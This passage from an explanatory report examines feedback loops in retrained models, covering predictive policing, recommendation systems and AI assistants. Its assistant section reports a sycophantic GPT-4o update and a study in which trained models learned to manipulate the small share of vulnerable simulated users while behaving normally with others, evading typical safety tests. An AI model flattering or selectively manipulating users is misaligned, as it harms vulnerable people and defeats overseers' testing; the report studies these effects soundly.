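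If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting record and early chance discoveries. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In this report's notation, b is exactly 1, because the new data have on average the same proportions as the old record and so don't correct it.

If the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100% with certainty. The correct share, by the standard of patrolling in proportion to crime, would be about 52%. The mathematical result does not reveal how long this takes, but an original calculation can. Suppose A receives a share x of the patrols. Its expected share of newly discovered crime is

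0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)].

Full retraining on the newest data would set the next share of patrols to this value, so the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B would be multiplied by 10/11 every round. With a growing record, the ratio eventually shrinks only as t^(−1/11), where t is the number of rounds. The table assumes equal patrols at the start and an initial record as large as one round of discoveries, and it leaves out random variation.

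| Rounds | A's share of patrols, newest data only | A's share of patrols, growing record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 45% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 40% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 35% |

Both methods lead to the same bad outcome, but a police force that refitted to the newest data would soon notice that it had abandoned A. If it instead used a growing record, with one round per day, A's share would fall by only about five percentage points between day 100 and day 1,000. A larger starting record would make the drift even slower.

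Crimes that residents report can prevent the complete runaway, because these reports arrive even from areas without patrols. Ensign and colleagues derive A's long-run share as

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ].

Here λ is A's true share of crime, and κ is the total rate of reports from both areas divided by the difference in their discovery rates, after weighting reports and discoveries by their importance in the data. With the rates above, λ is 47.6%. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, A ends with 46.4% of patrols, close to its true share of crime. If reports have a tenth of the weight of discoveries, A ends with 37.6%.

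The researchers also show how to filter the data before they reach the prediction software, which prevents the runaway and recovers the true crime rates. One such filter keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − x and a discovery in B with probability x. Crime in A then enters the record at a rate of 0.10x(1 − x) and crime in B at 0.11x(1 − x), so their ratio is correct however patrols are currently divided. Such a filter cannot correct biased reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that districts where victims report fewer crimes received too few predicted hotspots.

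More detailed simulations have produced mixed results. In 2016, Lum and Isaac applied PredPol, a commercial system that models crimes in the same way as earthquakes and aftershocks, to drug offences in Oakland. It repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive systems with traditional hot spots policing, which directs officers to areas with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over this period, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. In some cases, the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies.

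Evidence from actual policing is scarce. In a randomised trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. But Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine the long-term effects of feedback. A difference that grows as slowly as the one in the table would probably not show up in such a trial.

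### Recommendation

Large platforms often combine full retraining with incremental updates. In 2014, Facebook engineers described an advertising system that could refit its decision trees every day or so while a simpler model that used the trees' output learned from clicks almost in real time. ByteDance's Monolith, a recommendation system described in 2022, first trains on stored data and then continues to learn from users' latest actions. Both teams measured how well their systems predicted users' behaviour, but neither measured how the updates changed it.

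Small steps can add up quickly if they are frequent. Suppose a platform updates a watch-time forecast 10,000 times a day with η = 0.001, and viewers react immediately. With b = 0.9, a day of updates shrinks the error to 37% of its starting value, while one daily refit shrinks it only to 90%. With b = 1.2, a day of updates multiplies the error by about 7.4, while the refit multiplies it by 1.2. Incremental updates therefore slow a growing error only if the platform does not take enough of them to offset their smaller size.

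Trials on a small share of users can hide strong feedback. Suppose a platform shows a new model to 5% of users and trains it on data from everyone, while the other 95% keep a fixed old model. If the feedback coefficient b is 1.2, the new model's feedback on its own training data is 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, and retraining settles almost immediately. Once every user has the new model, the coefficient rises to 1.2 and the forecasts diverge. Training only on data from the 5% who see the new model would reveal the problem, but would leave much less data to train on.

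Most research on how such loops affect users relies on simulations. Adam and colleagues cite Mansoury and colleagues (2020) on how recommendations can make popular items more popular, reduce variety and make users' tastes more alike. The news simulation by Krueger and colleagues also changed users' interests, although selection between model versions caused part of that effect. For real-world evidence, Adam and colleagues cite Malik's (2020) study of Zillow, a property website that publishes estimated house prices. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly when they were too high.

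Whether retraining amplifies a bias also depends on how a system turns probabilities into output. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports that retraining can make a model more useful while increasing its biases, and that models whose outputs resemble random samples from their training data tend to be more stable. Suppose 60% of the people whom human annotators label as cooks are women, and half of the next training set comes from the model. If the model always picks the more common answer, the share of women among cooks in that set rises to 80%, whereas picking women 60% of the time leaves the share unchanged. Full retraining would produce the biased 80% in one round, while incremental updates would approach it over many rounds.

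### AI assistants

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

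OpenAI made this update by repeating post-training, the stage that shapes how an already trained model behaves, with several changes that had each looked beneficial, so it was neither a refit from scratch nor a single gradient step. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the launch specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The failure is well documented, but the explanation for it is OpenAI's own early assessment. The episode is evidence that user ratings can push a model in a bad direction, but OpenAI withdrew the model too quickly for it to show whether the effect grows over repeated updates.

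Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggest the pressure could persist. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. An operator who trained on such ratings would therefore reward flattery despite its harmful effects.

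Averages can also hide the effect. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate that 2% while behaving normally with everyone else. A safety test on typical users could have missed the manipulation.

In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed the lock-in hypothesis, which describes a slower loop. A language model learns people's beliefs from their writing and repeats them to users, whose beliefs become firmer and then enter the next model's training data. Over time, views may become less diverse and false beliefs harder to correct. The researchers found support for the hypothesis in simulations with language models. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found that the diversity of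 ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. These records are observational, so the drops could instead reflect changes in who used the service and how they used it. The records also do not show that users' changed beliefs entered later training data, which the full loop requires.

Prediction error could be a poor warning sign for this loop, as an original example shows. Suppose an assistant always expresses the average opinion of its users, and after each round every user moves 5% of the way towards it. After 50 rounds, differences between users have shrunk to about 8% of their original size, but the average has not changed. Neither full retraining nor gradient steps change the assistant, because it already fits the average. Meanwhile, its squared error in predicting users' opinions falls by almost 10% per round. If the average opinion was false at the start, it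 remains false, and users disagree with it less.

### Abrupt failure and slow drift

Operators often decide whether an update is safe by comparing the new model with the one it replaces. This works much better for large changes than for small ones. For example, a travel-time forecast might have b = 1.2 and an alarm that goes off when one update changes the forecast by more than a minute. Full retraining changes the forecast by 20% of its current error, so the alarm goes off once the error exceeds 5 minutes. A gradient step with η = 0.02 changes it by only 0.4% of the error, so the error must exceed 250 minutes. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one would remove this difference, because the small changes add up.

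Fully retrained models can also drift slowly. As the police record grows, patrols shift by a tiny amount each day, and the hospital model in Toronto would lose less than 2% of its ranking accuracy per retraining. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, performance fell mostly in the early retrainings and then levelled off. A hospital that began comparing successive versions only after that point would find little change, even though the model remained much worse than the original.

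Slow drift is probably a greater large-scale risk than sudden failure, mainly because it can remove the evidence needed to detect it. After a sudden failure, the operator still has recent data from before the change and can restore the previous model, as OpenAI did. After years of drift, the previous model has the same problem, and most recent data reflect the model's influence. But there is only weak evidence that such drift is already happening on a large scale. The clearest examples are simulations, and the best-documented failure of an AI assistant was abrupt.

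Large, visible changes can also be unsafe. Many users noticed the sycophancy of OpenAI's update within days, but the company's own numerical tests had not detected it. Withdrawing a model does not undo the medical decisions, arrests or changes of belief that followed from its predictions.

Detecting slow drift requires a measurement that the model does not influence. A hospital can withhold scores for randomly chosen patients, and a police force can send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. A similar comparison for AI assistants would be harder, since people who never use one still talk to people who do and read what they write.
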